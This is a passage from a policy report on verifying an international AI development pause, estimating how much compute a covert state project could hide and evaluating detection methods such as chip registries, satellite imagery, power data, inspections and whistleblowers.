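Chinese developers have also trained large models on chips that the controls allowed. The best-documented example is DeepSeek-V3, trained on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first export controls. It does 16-bit arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has slower links to other chips.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to calculate the total compute in two ways. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. At six FLOP per active parameter per token:

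6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The other way starts from the hardware. All stages of training together took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. At a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s, the chips could have done 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation gives 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two results agree if utilisation was about 33 per cent, or closer to 35 per cent for pretraining alone.

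DeepSeek did much of this work in 8-bit arithmetic, and the run achieved about 17 per cent of the chips' peak 8-bit speed, whereas Scher and colleagues assumed 50 per cent. At DeepSeek's efficiency, 16 H100s would need almost six years, rather than two, to reach the MIRI draft's training limit. Sixteen chips could probably run more efficiently, since DeepSeek had to coordinate 2,048 over slower links, but two years looks optimistic.

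DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links by overlapping communication with computation, so that chips rarely had to wait for data. They also reduced the memory needed for training, and reported that they never had to return to an earlier saved state. The restrictions on the H800 evidently took up engineering time but did not prevent a run more than three times the MIRI draft's limit.

DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, or about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation, which is below the level at which the draft would require developers to report a run. That figure excludes the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model from which DeepSeek-V3 learned during post-training. Developers now often use far more compute for reinforcement learning, but a covert project that could copy an existing model's abilities in the same way might stay below the draft's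 post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP.

### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese-made chips are slower than Nvidia's latest, so developers who use them face many of the same problems as an evader using older chips. The strongest example is LongCat-2.0, a language model that the delivery company Meituan released in 2026. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token, trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. Training at that scale takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the MIRI draft's limit and a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute.

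Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips but does not name their maker. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, concludes that they were probably Huawei's Ascend 910B or something similar, because they had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer models. The 910B is roughly as fast as an A100, so if Cunningham is right, LongCat-2.0 is the nearest thing to a public demonstration of large-scale training on chips of the A100's generation.

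Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, around 9,000 H100s could have done the same work in that time, so one H100 would have replaced five or six of the Chinese chips. By peak speed alone, it would have replaced about three. The ratios differ because Cunningham assumes that the Chinese chips achieved 30 per cent utilisation while training and lost 25 to 60 per cent of the time to failures, restarts and communication, which implies an overall utilisation of 12 to 22 per cent. A project with A100s might therefore need about twice as many as the 40 per cent assumption suggests, or more. But Meituan has not published the run's actual length or efficiency, so this is an informed guess.

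TechRadar, citing Meituan's account, reported that memory was the main bottleneck and that engineers had to build extra systems to keep training stable. Meituan split the work across the chips in six ways, checked for memory errors and arranged the connections to raise throughput by about 30 per cent. It reports that it never had to return to an earlier saved state, though nobody outside the company can verify this. According to Cunningham, independent tests put the finished model around the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well behind the best American models.

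Other claims are smaller or less certain. In November 2026 the state-owned carrier China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters that it says it trained entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips (Faisal 2026, *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*). A Huawei-led team says it post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,000 910C chips (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). A SemiAnalysis study of Huawei's servers implies a peak speed of about 780 TFLOP/s for each 910C. At 30 per cent utilisation, 1,000 of them could exceed the MIRI draft's post-training limit in five days.

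It is less clear whether DeepSeek pretrained the original model on Huawei chips. DeepSeek said only that the model could run on them, and two people in the chip industry told The Business Times (*Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*) that the company had trained it on Nvidia hardware. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs. Epoch AI likewise reports that developers prefer Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese ones is buggy and poorly documented. Still, Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, found a growing number of Chinese developers trying domestic chips for the earlier stages of training.

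Using more chips to make up for weaker ones also takes more power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for its computers. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 kilowatts for an actual H100, including its share of the server's power.

A project that collected whatever chips it could find would also have trouble combining them in one training run, because chips from different Chinese makers use different software, number formats and connections. Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone had trained one large model across several makers' chips. The mixed chips could still run experiments, which matter because the final run may account for a fifth or less of a programme's total compute. If the share were a fifth, repeating LongCat-2.0 from scratch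 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all.

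## Forecasts of how much compute a covert project could obtain

Smuggling records show how many chips went missing under one set of rules. Under a pause, governments would know that inspectors were coming, so estimating how many chips they could still hide, and how much AI progress they could make with them, requires a forecast. The AI Futures Project published probably the most detailed one in a supplement on covert AI projects, released with Plan A in July 2026. Larsen (2026), the plan's lead author, calls the modelling a best guess in *Plan A*, a follow-up post on open research questions. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and still have "substantial uncertainty".

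### Where the hidden chips would come from

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their chips and admit each other's inspectors. A covert project could keep back existing chips or take new ones from the factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, treats new chips as the easier source to close off, because so few companies design or make them. Auditors at the factories would check that every chip went to a licensed data centre. If that worked, a covert project would have the most chips on the day of the deal and lose some each year as they failed.

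Existing chips are harder to trace. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultancy's guide written with AI help, describes the scenario's search for them. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare first. Within a year the count covers every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, which is about 2,800 H100-equivalents worth $18 million. Investigators still can't trace about 1 per cent of sales to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had retired the chips. Analysts later use satellite images to find data centres that hold half of this compute. Both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest.

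At the scenario's price, 500,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $3.2 billion, which a major state could easily afford. But if the state bought them only from companies too small to be counted, it would need at least 179 sellers, any of which might reveal the purchases.

### How large the hidden stock might be

The forecasters assume that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times as many as at the end of 2025. In the branch of the scenario with a covert project, the project has about 500,000 of them, or 0.25 per cent of the world total.

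Other figures are higher. Online discussion of the supplement quotes an 80 per cent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of world AI compute for what a state could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence. It also quotes a median of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents before accounting for the chance of detection. Astral Codex Ten puts the hidden share at 1.5 per cent. Hamamoto points out a different figure in the scenario itself, where each government is confident by the end of 2029 that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent.

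These percentages measure different things. Untraced sales include scrapped chips that nobody can use. A state might also divert chips in a way that made its rival suspicious but left no proof, and the interval leaves open what the rival would do then. The table applies each share to the same 200 million chips and converts it into training compute, at 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit speed:

| Estimate | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents | FLOP in one year | Multiple of Grok 4 |
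|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the quoted interval | 0.1% | 200,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 5 |
| Covert project in the scenario branch | 0.25% | 500,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 12 |
| Sales still untraced after the satellite search | 0.5% | 1 million | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 25 |
| Quoted median, before detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 37 |
| High end of the quoted interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 3.5 × 10²⁸ | 70 |
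| Astral Codex Ten | 1.5% | 3 million | 3.7 × 10²⁸ | 75 |

The last two columns are upper limits, because they assume that every chip works on one model all year. If only a fifth of the compute went to the final training run, the project in the scenario branch could train a model each year with about 2.5 times the compute of Grok 4.

A project would also struggle to put so many chips in one place. With their servers and cooling, 500,000 H100s would draw about 700 MW, an eighth of New York City's average use. Newer chips with the same total speed would need about 400 MW. Splitting the H100s into groups of 16, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered, would require more than 31,000 sites. That is over six times as many sites as the largest network in Rahman's main results, which already wasted most of its compute because of slow links and small memories.

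Past smuggling suggests that the forecast shares are not too high. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the time, twice the highest share in the table. Smugglers did better than forecasters once thought likely. CNAS (2023) estimated that, in the best case for smugglers, about 4 per cent of the AI chips made in 2025 could end up in China illegally, but warned that many of its inputs were subjective. If about 140,000 of the 660,000 arrived in 2024, as CNAS later estimated, the rest equal roughly 4 per cent of the compute added worldwide in 2025.

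Chinese buyers can use smuggled chips openly, so the Chinese government could make the owners declare them if it wanted the deal to work, or collect them if it wanted to cheat. Even if 9 per cent of the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 failed each year, about 500,000 H100-equivalents would still work at the start of 2029. These could supply the whole covert project in the scenario if the government could gather them from many scattered owners without anyone noticing.

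### Why a tiny share can still be a large training run

As the world's stock of chips grows, a covert project that obtains a fixed percentage of it would have more chips. Matching Grok 4's training compute in a year takes 40,000 H100s, which was 0.2 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 but would be 0.02 per cent at the start of 2029. The covert project's 500,000 chips could reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than an hour and a half.

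The forecasters assume that lawful developers would use about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents for AI research and development. That comes to about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP a year, or 200 times the covert project's total. If frontier training runs continued to grow fivefold a year after Grok 4, they would reach about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP by early 2029. A run of that size would take the covert project more than 20 years on its hidden chips.

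A covert project could therefore train a model much larger than the largest known models of 2025 and still be far behind its contemporaries. That would not reassure Scher and colleagues, but the slow-progress argument in Plan A is mostly about whether a cheater could gain a decisive advantage over others.

### Why the forecasters expect slow progress

According to Astral Codex Ten, the team calculated that a state with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would need "north of a decade" to reach a decisive strategic advantage. The reasoning is that AI research depends on experiments that need compute, and a covert project would have far less of it than a normal one.

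Larsen gives the team's estimate of how much this matters. With a tenth of the compute for research and development, an intelligence explosion (the period when AI systems rapidly speed up AI research) would take six times as long, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. Larsen doesn't say that the same factor applies to every further tenfold cut. If it did, the slowdown would be:

slowdown = k^(log₁₀ R)

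Here k is the slowdown from one tenfold cut, and R is the number of times more research compute the lawful developers have. These are the results when all the lawful developers together have 100 million H100-equivalents for research:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | R | Slowdown if k = 3.5 | Slowdown if k = 6 | Slowdown if k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 500 | 29 | 126 | 274 |
| 500,000 | 200 | 18 | 62 | 120 |
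| 1.5 million | 67 | 10 | 26 | 44 |
| 3 million | 33 | 7 | 15 | 24 |

Hamamoto reports the team's estimate that, in an unrestrained race, going from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over would take about a year. A project slowed by a given factor would therefore need roughly that many years. With three million hidden chips, or 1.5 per cent, it would need about 15 years, which is consistent with "north of a decade".

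The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because no single company would have all the research compute. If the one-year estimate describes a leading company with a quarter of that compute, 3 million hidden chips would take only about five years and 500,000 would take 21. The lawful stock would also be larger by 2030, when the scenario's race begins in earnest, which would lengthen both times.

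Nearly all the inputs to this calculation are projections or judgements. The world's stock in 2029 is an extrapolation from chip sales. The hidden share is mostly judgement, and varying it across the 15-fold range in the table changes the answer about eightfold. The value of k matters about as much. Larsen says most of the uncertainty in k comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now, for which published estimates vary enormously. Utilisation hardly affects the comparison, because a change that applies to both sides cancels out.

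The scenario's dates leave little room for error. The deal begins in 2029, and lawful developers resume the climb to superintelligence 11 years later, in 2040. From 2035 until then, they hold their systems at the level of top human experts, while a covert project would be free to continue. A covert project that needed seven years could finish before lawful developers resume, but one that needed 15 would be too late.

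The team answers that other governments would have found the project by then. They think inspectors would very likely detect a project with 500,000 chips, and they are even more confident that by 2040 better technology, such as lie detectors and ways to check a data centre's work without exposing private data, would have ruled out any covert project. Nobody has a reliable lie detector today, so safety in the later years depends partly on whether the predicted inventions arrive.

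### Whether better methods would leak

A covert project would progress faster if it could use lawful developers' discoveries, and Plan A would publish nearly all AI research. The team's main defence against this is to have lawful developers improve their models more through larger training runs than through better algorithms. Hamamoto argues for this because a government can switch off a data centre, but nobody can recall an algorithm after it leaks. Published research would then be of limited use to a covert project, which wouldn't have enough compute for the larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues give this some support, finding that the largest past improvements in algorithms mattered most at large scale.

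Holding algorithms back for a decade would be hard, however, while millions of chips and very capable AI systems worked on AI research. If leaked methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, then after five years 500,000 hidden chips would do as much as about 120 million chips using 2029 methods, which is more than all the research compute lawful developers had at the start. With a factor of 1.5, the hidden chips would do as much as 3.8 million. Over a long pause, this rate affects the forecast far more than any other input, and past data can't test the assumption that the plan would succeed in restraining algorithms.

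A project could also steal a finished model or train its own on a lawful model's answers. In the scenario, developers resume scaling in January 2030, once they are confident they can prevent theft. Larsen says they could stay paused longer without that confidence, but that the plan depends on governments eventually agreeing on whether theft is possible. He also asks for better ways to limit what a project could learn from a model's answers. Stolen weights would let a covert project start from the lawful frontier, so the long times in the table would apply only to progress it made after the theft.

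### Whether lawful growth gives cheats more to take

In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, 300 times the stock at the start of 2029. If inspectors lost track of one in ten thousand, a covert project could have 6 million, 12 times as many as it has in the scenario branch. Factory audits would have to miss a far smaller share of chips than the first count of existing chips, which misses about one in a hundred.

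Larsen summarises a related objection from Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who argues that Plan A would build up "dry tinder", a huge stock of chips that the rules keep out of the most dangerous research. If the rules broke down, the chips' owners could quickly redirect them to that research. Larsen accepts that a version of Plan A could limit compute instead of algorithms, and says it would be easier to enforce. But this version would give up part of the defence against leaks, because more of the lawful progress would come from methods that a covert project could copy.

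One argument for letting the chip industry keep growing is that 500,000 hidden chips would be less than a hundred-thousandth of the world's compute by 2034. If governments instead dismantled the industry, as some supporters of a stricter halt suggest, a project with 100,000 hidden chips could be the most powerful AI effort in the world. In a year, it could train a model with 2.5 times the training compute of Grok 4.

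Critics reply that a covert project wouldn't need to match the lawful stock of chips if it could seize some of them. Under Plan A, a state that secretly built a smarter AI could move a few per cent of the lawful chips out of reach of attack, run its AI on them, and use the robots and drones that a booming economy had already produced. In a world with few chips or robots, the state would first have to build factories, which other states could see and bomb.

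Plan A offers a partial answer, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Hamamoto explains that each power would put new data centres where the other could seize or threaten them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Each would destroy its own chips before letting the other capture them. This could make an open attempt to seize compute self-defeating, but it does little to stop chips from going missing one shipment at a time.

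### Whether fear would deter governments from cheating

Some people doubt that either power would attempt a covert project. They argue that a government frightened enough to sign a pause agreement would be too frightened to build what it had agreed to prevent. They also think spies would probably discover any attempt, and that a rival that took the danger seriously would then bomb the site. One sceptic puts the chance of discovery by espionage at over 70 per cent, and cannot think of any country besides these two powers that could hide 100,000 chips.

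A reply from game theory is that even if both governments set the limit on AI at the level that is best for them jointly, each has a private reason to exceed it. Going slightly over would add some risk for both, but would give the one that did it an edge over the other. That edge doesn't count in the joint calculation because one side's gain is the other's loss. If the governments feared AI more, they would choose a lower limit, but they would have the same temptation to exceed it.

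That argument explains why fear alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show that cheating would be worthwhile. At a 70 per cent chance of discovery, a government would have to value success at more than 2.3 times the damage it expected if caught. If that damage included air strikes, cheating for a slight edge would make no sense, though a government that expected to gain lasting military dominance might take the risk. Countries also sometimes keep promises when breaking them would benefit them. The supplement's estimates of how much a state could hide don't account for whether it would choose to, so the overall risk is lower than those estimates by an unknown amount.

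### What an earlier start would change

At the end of 2025 the world had about a tenth of the compute the forecasters expect for 2029. If a covert project could hide the same share of this smaller stock, 1.5 per cent would give it 300,000 H100-equivalents instead of 3 million, and 0.25 per cent would give it 50,000. In a year, even 50,000 could provide slightly more compute than was used to train Grok 4. But by Larsen's estimate, having a tenth of the chips would make the project's later progress about six times slower. The best models available to steal would also be weaker than in 2029.

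The share might change, though. The chips already smuggled into China probably outnumber those of the covert project in the 2029 scenario. The equipment for monitoring declared data centres isn't ready, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that developing it would take one or two years, so an early pause would have to begin with cruder checks.

An early pause would also have to last longer. Astral Codex Ten cites the arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow as the clearest precedent for a deal that lasts decades and then collapses, and notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran survived barely two years. Others worry that if the United States stopped at the level of its best current models, Chinese developers could catch up to the same limit, and dozens of companies might then restart the race from the same point if the pause collapsed. An early pause would probably leave less compute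 for a covert project to hide, but the project would have more years to use it.

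## Studies of how hidden chips and sites could be found

All forecasts of covert projects depend on how many chips inspectors would miss. Nobody has searched a country for undeclared AI chips, so research on how to do it consists mostly of expert judgement, rough calculations and comparisons with arms control. The main exception is a study of satellite images of real data centres.

Scher and colleagues rate the search methods by how useful they would be for finding groups of chips of different sizes. These ratings are for inspectors checking another country, which is the harder task if the state itself runs the covert project:

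| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | High | High | High | High |
| Black-market monitoring | High | High | High | High |
| Whistleblowers | High | High | High | High |
| Inspections | High | High | High | Some |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Satellite and aerial images | High | Some | None | None |
| Power monitoring | High | None | None | None |

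These ratings are opinions, and some are hard to explain. For example, Scher and colleagues rate sales records as only somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory for 100 chips or fewer, even though that government would see all the records, while foreign inspectors might see only samples.

The draft treaty allows 120 days to find every group of chips above the registration threshold, but its appendix on the search has a slower timetable. Inspectors would find groups of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. On the draft's optimistic assumptions, a group at any of the three cut-off sizes would take about as long to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself as inspectors would have to find it. But six groups of 20 chips working together could reach that limit in about 97 days if slow links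 between them caused no delay, and under this timetable inspectors might not find them for two years.

### Sales records, registries and counts

Inspectors could track new chips from the factory. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced chips.

To find chips already in use, officials would start by comparing the sales records of chip makers, server makers and distributors with what owners declare. Scher and colleagues think even a classified government programme probably bought its chips through channels that investigators can trace. But they would ask for records from only the previous few years, which would miss many first sales of V100s and A100s. Even complete records would identify only the first buyer, who may since have sold, scrapped or stored the chip. The draft would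 therefore have inspectors watch the repair trade as well as smugglers, and governments could buy broken chips to prevent their repair.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) also suggest checking customs records for regions that import far more chips than their declared data centres need, and bank records for unusually large payments for AI hardware. These checks would be better at detecting a frontier-scale project, which would spend over a billion dollars on H100s, than a node just below the registration threshold. Such a node would cost about half a million dollars, which is an ordinary equipment purchase for many companies.

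Once governments have located chips, they need to know if any leave. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of owners and locations, which they think could be ready within a year. Inspectors would visit each site and check a random sample of the chips listed there. If a share f of them is missing and inspectors look for n, then:

chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Inspectors who look for 100 of a site's chips have a 99 per cent chance of noticing if 5 per cent are missing, but only a 63 per cent chance if 1 per cent are. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1 per cent is 1,000 chips, which could reach the draft's training limit in a month. Inspectors would need to look for about 300 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a loss of that size. Because chips could also move between visits, Scher and Thiergart suggest permanent cameras.

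Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would answer signals from several servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would limit how far the chip could be from that server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds would put the chip within 300 kilometres. This method works only if nobody can copy a secret key stored inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect the key from a capable state, and they expect more secure chips to take at least two years to develop. Engineers could perhaps add a separate device to older chips sooner, but inspectors would have to find those chips first.

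### What satellite images show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines what a trained analyst can learn from ordinary satellite photographs. It covers a data centre under construction in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which has about 200,000 chips.

The images of Ajman contradicted the developer, Khazna, which announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A photograph taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. At Colossus, the analyst identified the main hall, substations, gas turbines, backup generators and cooling equipment. From the size of one substation, she estimated its capacity at about 150 megawatts (MW), in line with what the local utility had announced. An estimate of the whole site's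 power based on its cooling equipment was much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The photographs could not show chips, servers or indoor cooling equipment.

Overhead images can also reveal rule-breaking at a known site. In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although the authorities had offered xAI permits for only 15. By October, a satellite image showed 12.

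But the locations of both sites were public, so the study only tested how well images describe a data centre that has already been found. Its author thinks this kind of imagery is poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Even very large ones can look like generic buildings, and smaller ones may occupy existing commercial or industrial premises. The study also concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, enough for roughly 36,000 to 71,000 H100s with their servers and cooling. Ten thousand H100s need only about 14 MW, so the study doesn't test the high rating that Scher and colleagues give satellites for sites of that size.

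Khazna's plan for Ajman gives some idea of what a smaller site might look like. It had 20 halls of 5 MW each on 100,000 square metres, so each hall would take up at most 5,000 square metres, no more than many warehouses. One hall could power between 3,500 and 4,000 H100s. Matching their computing speed with V100s would take three or four halls.

Infrared images might reveal more than visible-light ones. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising because computing equipment gives off a lot of heat that is difficult to mask. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, but the Federation of American Scientists leaves testing them on data centres to future research. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so a site that draws little power will be faint in infrared.

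### Electricity data

Scher and Thiergart calculate that a site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think this is probably too little to expose a secret data centre, since by one 2023 estimate about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity of more than 10 MW. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips would be much more conspicuous, because it would need as much power as a small city, delivered over large transmission lines. But aluminium smelters and desalination plants need similar lines, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter.

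Wasil and colleagues likewise think that rough measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations. The method will also become less effective as chips become more energy-efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computation per watt rises 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a data centre of a given speed would need about a tenth of the power after five years.

Old chips would make a large site easier to detect because they need more power for the same computing speed. Matching the speed of 5,000 H100s with V100s would take around 24 megawatts, enough to put the site among the world's larger data centres. Spreading the chips over many small sites would remove most of this disadvantage. A node of 16 H100s needs about 22 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. A node of 80 smaller-memory V100s, the most that the draft's memory test allows, would need about 48 kilowatts. Grid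 data would be unlikely to reveal either node.

### Inspections, insiders and intelligence agencies

Inspectors who enter a large data centre will recognise it immediately. Under the draft, a government that suspected another of hiding one would first ask for an explanation. The accused government would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If that didn't settle the matter, the first government could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious location, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

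Inspections are better for confirming a suspicion than for finding sites. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would need about 28 years to visit 500 data centres. They could not search ordinary buildings for a single rack of servers without other evidence of where to look.

That evidence may have to come from people. A data centre needs researchers, operators, cooling technicians and suppliers, any of whom could report it. Scher and colleagues expect that some would, because they think governments would sign such a treaty only if fear of AI was widespread. The draft treaty would protect informants and offer them asylum. American precedents include a 1949 law that lets the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to former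 Soviet scientists.

Governments could also pay informants. America's financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state might prevent employees from contacting inspectors, so they suggest regular in-person interviews, where staff could speak without having to make contact first.

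*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes is unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Old chips would probably help inspectors, because a site with V100s needs more technicians than an equally fast one with H100s. But a project with only two nodes might manage with two or three trusted people.

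Inspectors could also track researchers. Supporters of the draft estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to progress. If a group of them disappeared from public work without explanation, that would be a useful clue. Tracking researchers would be less useful for detecting a project that copied published methods and didn't need famous researchers.

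Intelligence agencies can look for all these signs without the other country's permission. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would rely heavily on these agencies, since it doesn't give the treaty organisation its own intelligence service. But agencies often can't reveal their sources, and Baker and colleagues note that other countries may have trouble checking the agencies' reports. An accusation based on secret evidence might justify an inspection even if it didn't convince anyone that a violation had occurred.

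### Whether to concentrate on chips

Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They think a state could probably hide sites of 5,000 chips if it had the chips, and that 20 such sites could replace one with 100,000. Even if splitting the work this way added 30 per cent to the cost, a state could afford it. More than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI, so searchers would spend much of their time on the wrong buildings. Scher and Thiergart do expect searches to help find sites with more than about 50,000 chips, and they would combine several methods.

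In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues likewise assume that developers will be able to train across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so monitoring would have to cover small data centres too. They think satellites and spies can reveal broadly what a state is doing, but that detailed checks need the state's cooperation.

Baker and colleagues put more emphasis on redundancy. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that if one fails another may still detect a violation. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images are only a supplement. The hardware layers need much more development and are most useful for chips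 that inspectors have already located, so early searches for hidden chips would depend mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

Those three may be less independent than they look. If each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a project and they worked independently, the combined chance would be 87.5 per cent. But all three depend partly on the same insiders, and might fail together if those people were loyal enough to stay silent. The combined chance could therefore be little better than 50 per cent.

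The two approaches are compatible, and which matters more depends on when a project obtained its chips. Tracking should work well for chips that leave a monitored factory, but an informant may be the only realistic lead on a V100 that has changed hands several times since 2017. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, whether at one site or many. A pair of nodes reaching 10²⁴ FLOP is far below that scale, so their optimism about layers doesn't extend to the smallest violations of the MIRI draft.

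### MIRI's answer to the objection that states would cheat

A common objection to the draft is that a state would sign it and then start a secret project. MIRI answers that governments frightened enough to sign would also accept invasive inspections, and pay for better ones if the first proved inadequate. It adds that states would be deterred from breaking the rules by the threat of sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on their AI hardware.

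MIRI doesn't claim that inspectors would find everything. One supporter of the draft guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain unmonitored, and expects the number to fall as chips wear out. Even 10,000 H100s in one place could reach the draft's training limit in three days. Split into 625 nodes of 16, they could supply about 12 times the limit in two years under the draft's original threshold, according to Rahman's simulator. If the guess is right, finding chips wouldn't be enough to prevent violations. The draft would also have to deter people from assembling unmonitored chips and limit the research that would make their work more dangerous.

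Many small nodes also weaken deterrence. Owning 16 H100s would be legal, so an inspector who found a node would have to show that it was working with others. A government would probably want strong evidence before bombing anything, and a few racks of servers in an office building would be an awkward target. A threat to bomb is more credible against a large secret data centre or the state's declared data centres, which the state presumably would not want to lose.

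### How size and running time affect the chance of discovery

A covert project can use fewer chips if it runs for longer, but that gives monitors more time to find it. If the chance of discovery is p each year, and each year is independent of the others, then over T years:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

If monitors had a 20 per cent chance of finding each covert project every year, they would find 36 per cent of them within two years, 67 per cent within five and 89 per cent within ten. If the annual chance were 5 per cent, they would find only 23 per cent within five years.

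No study has measured p, because investigators can't count the projects they never find. Epoch AI's guess at the share of chip smuggling that is discovered has the same problem, and it covers all discoveries so far rather than those in a single year.

The years may not be independent either. Suppose that half of all projects have a 40 per cent chance of discovery each year and the other half are so well hidden that they have none. The average in the first year is still 20 per cent, but monitors would find only 46 per cent within five years, because the projects that survive are mostly the well-hidden ones. The chance could also rise over time as staff leave or change their minds, search methods improve, and monitors compare records from different years that may look suspicious only together. Purchases and construction create a risk of discovery at the start that doesn't recur every year.

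Whether a smaller, longer run is safer for the evader depends on how fast the yearly risk rises with the number of chips. The risk can be written as a rate, r = −ln(1 − p), which avoids chances above 100 per cent. If r is proportional to Nᵃ, where N is the number of chips, and the running time is proportional to 1/N, the total exposure is proportional to N^(a−1). The table applies this to a project that wants to match Grok 4's training compute, assuming that one with 10,000 H100s has a 20 per cent chance of discovery each year:

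| Run | Risk rises more slowly than size (a = 0.5) | In proportion (a = 1) | Faster than size (a = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 H100s for 1 year | 36% | 59% | 83% |
| 20,000 for 2 years | 47% | 59% | 72% |
| 10,000 for 4 years | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| 4,000 for 10 years | 76% | 59% | 43% |

For satellites and power data, *a* is probably above 1 over much of this range, because they detect very large sites well but small ones hardly at all. For insiders it may be below 1, because a site with four times as many chips doesn't need four times as many people who understand its purpose. A smaller, longer run would therefore make a project harder to detect with satellites and power data but give its staff more time to talk. No available evidence shows which effect is larger.

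For a network of small nodes, the number of sites matters as well. If monitors have a chance q each year of recognising any one node as part of a covert project, and the nodes are independent, the chance of recognising at least one of n nodes within T years is 1 − (1 − q)^(nT). Over a two-year run:

| Nodes | Approximate compute in Rahman's estimates (FLOP) | q = 0.1% a year | q = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
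| 2 | 10²⁴ | 0.4% | 4% |
| 170 | 10²⁵ | 29% | 97% |

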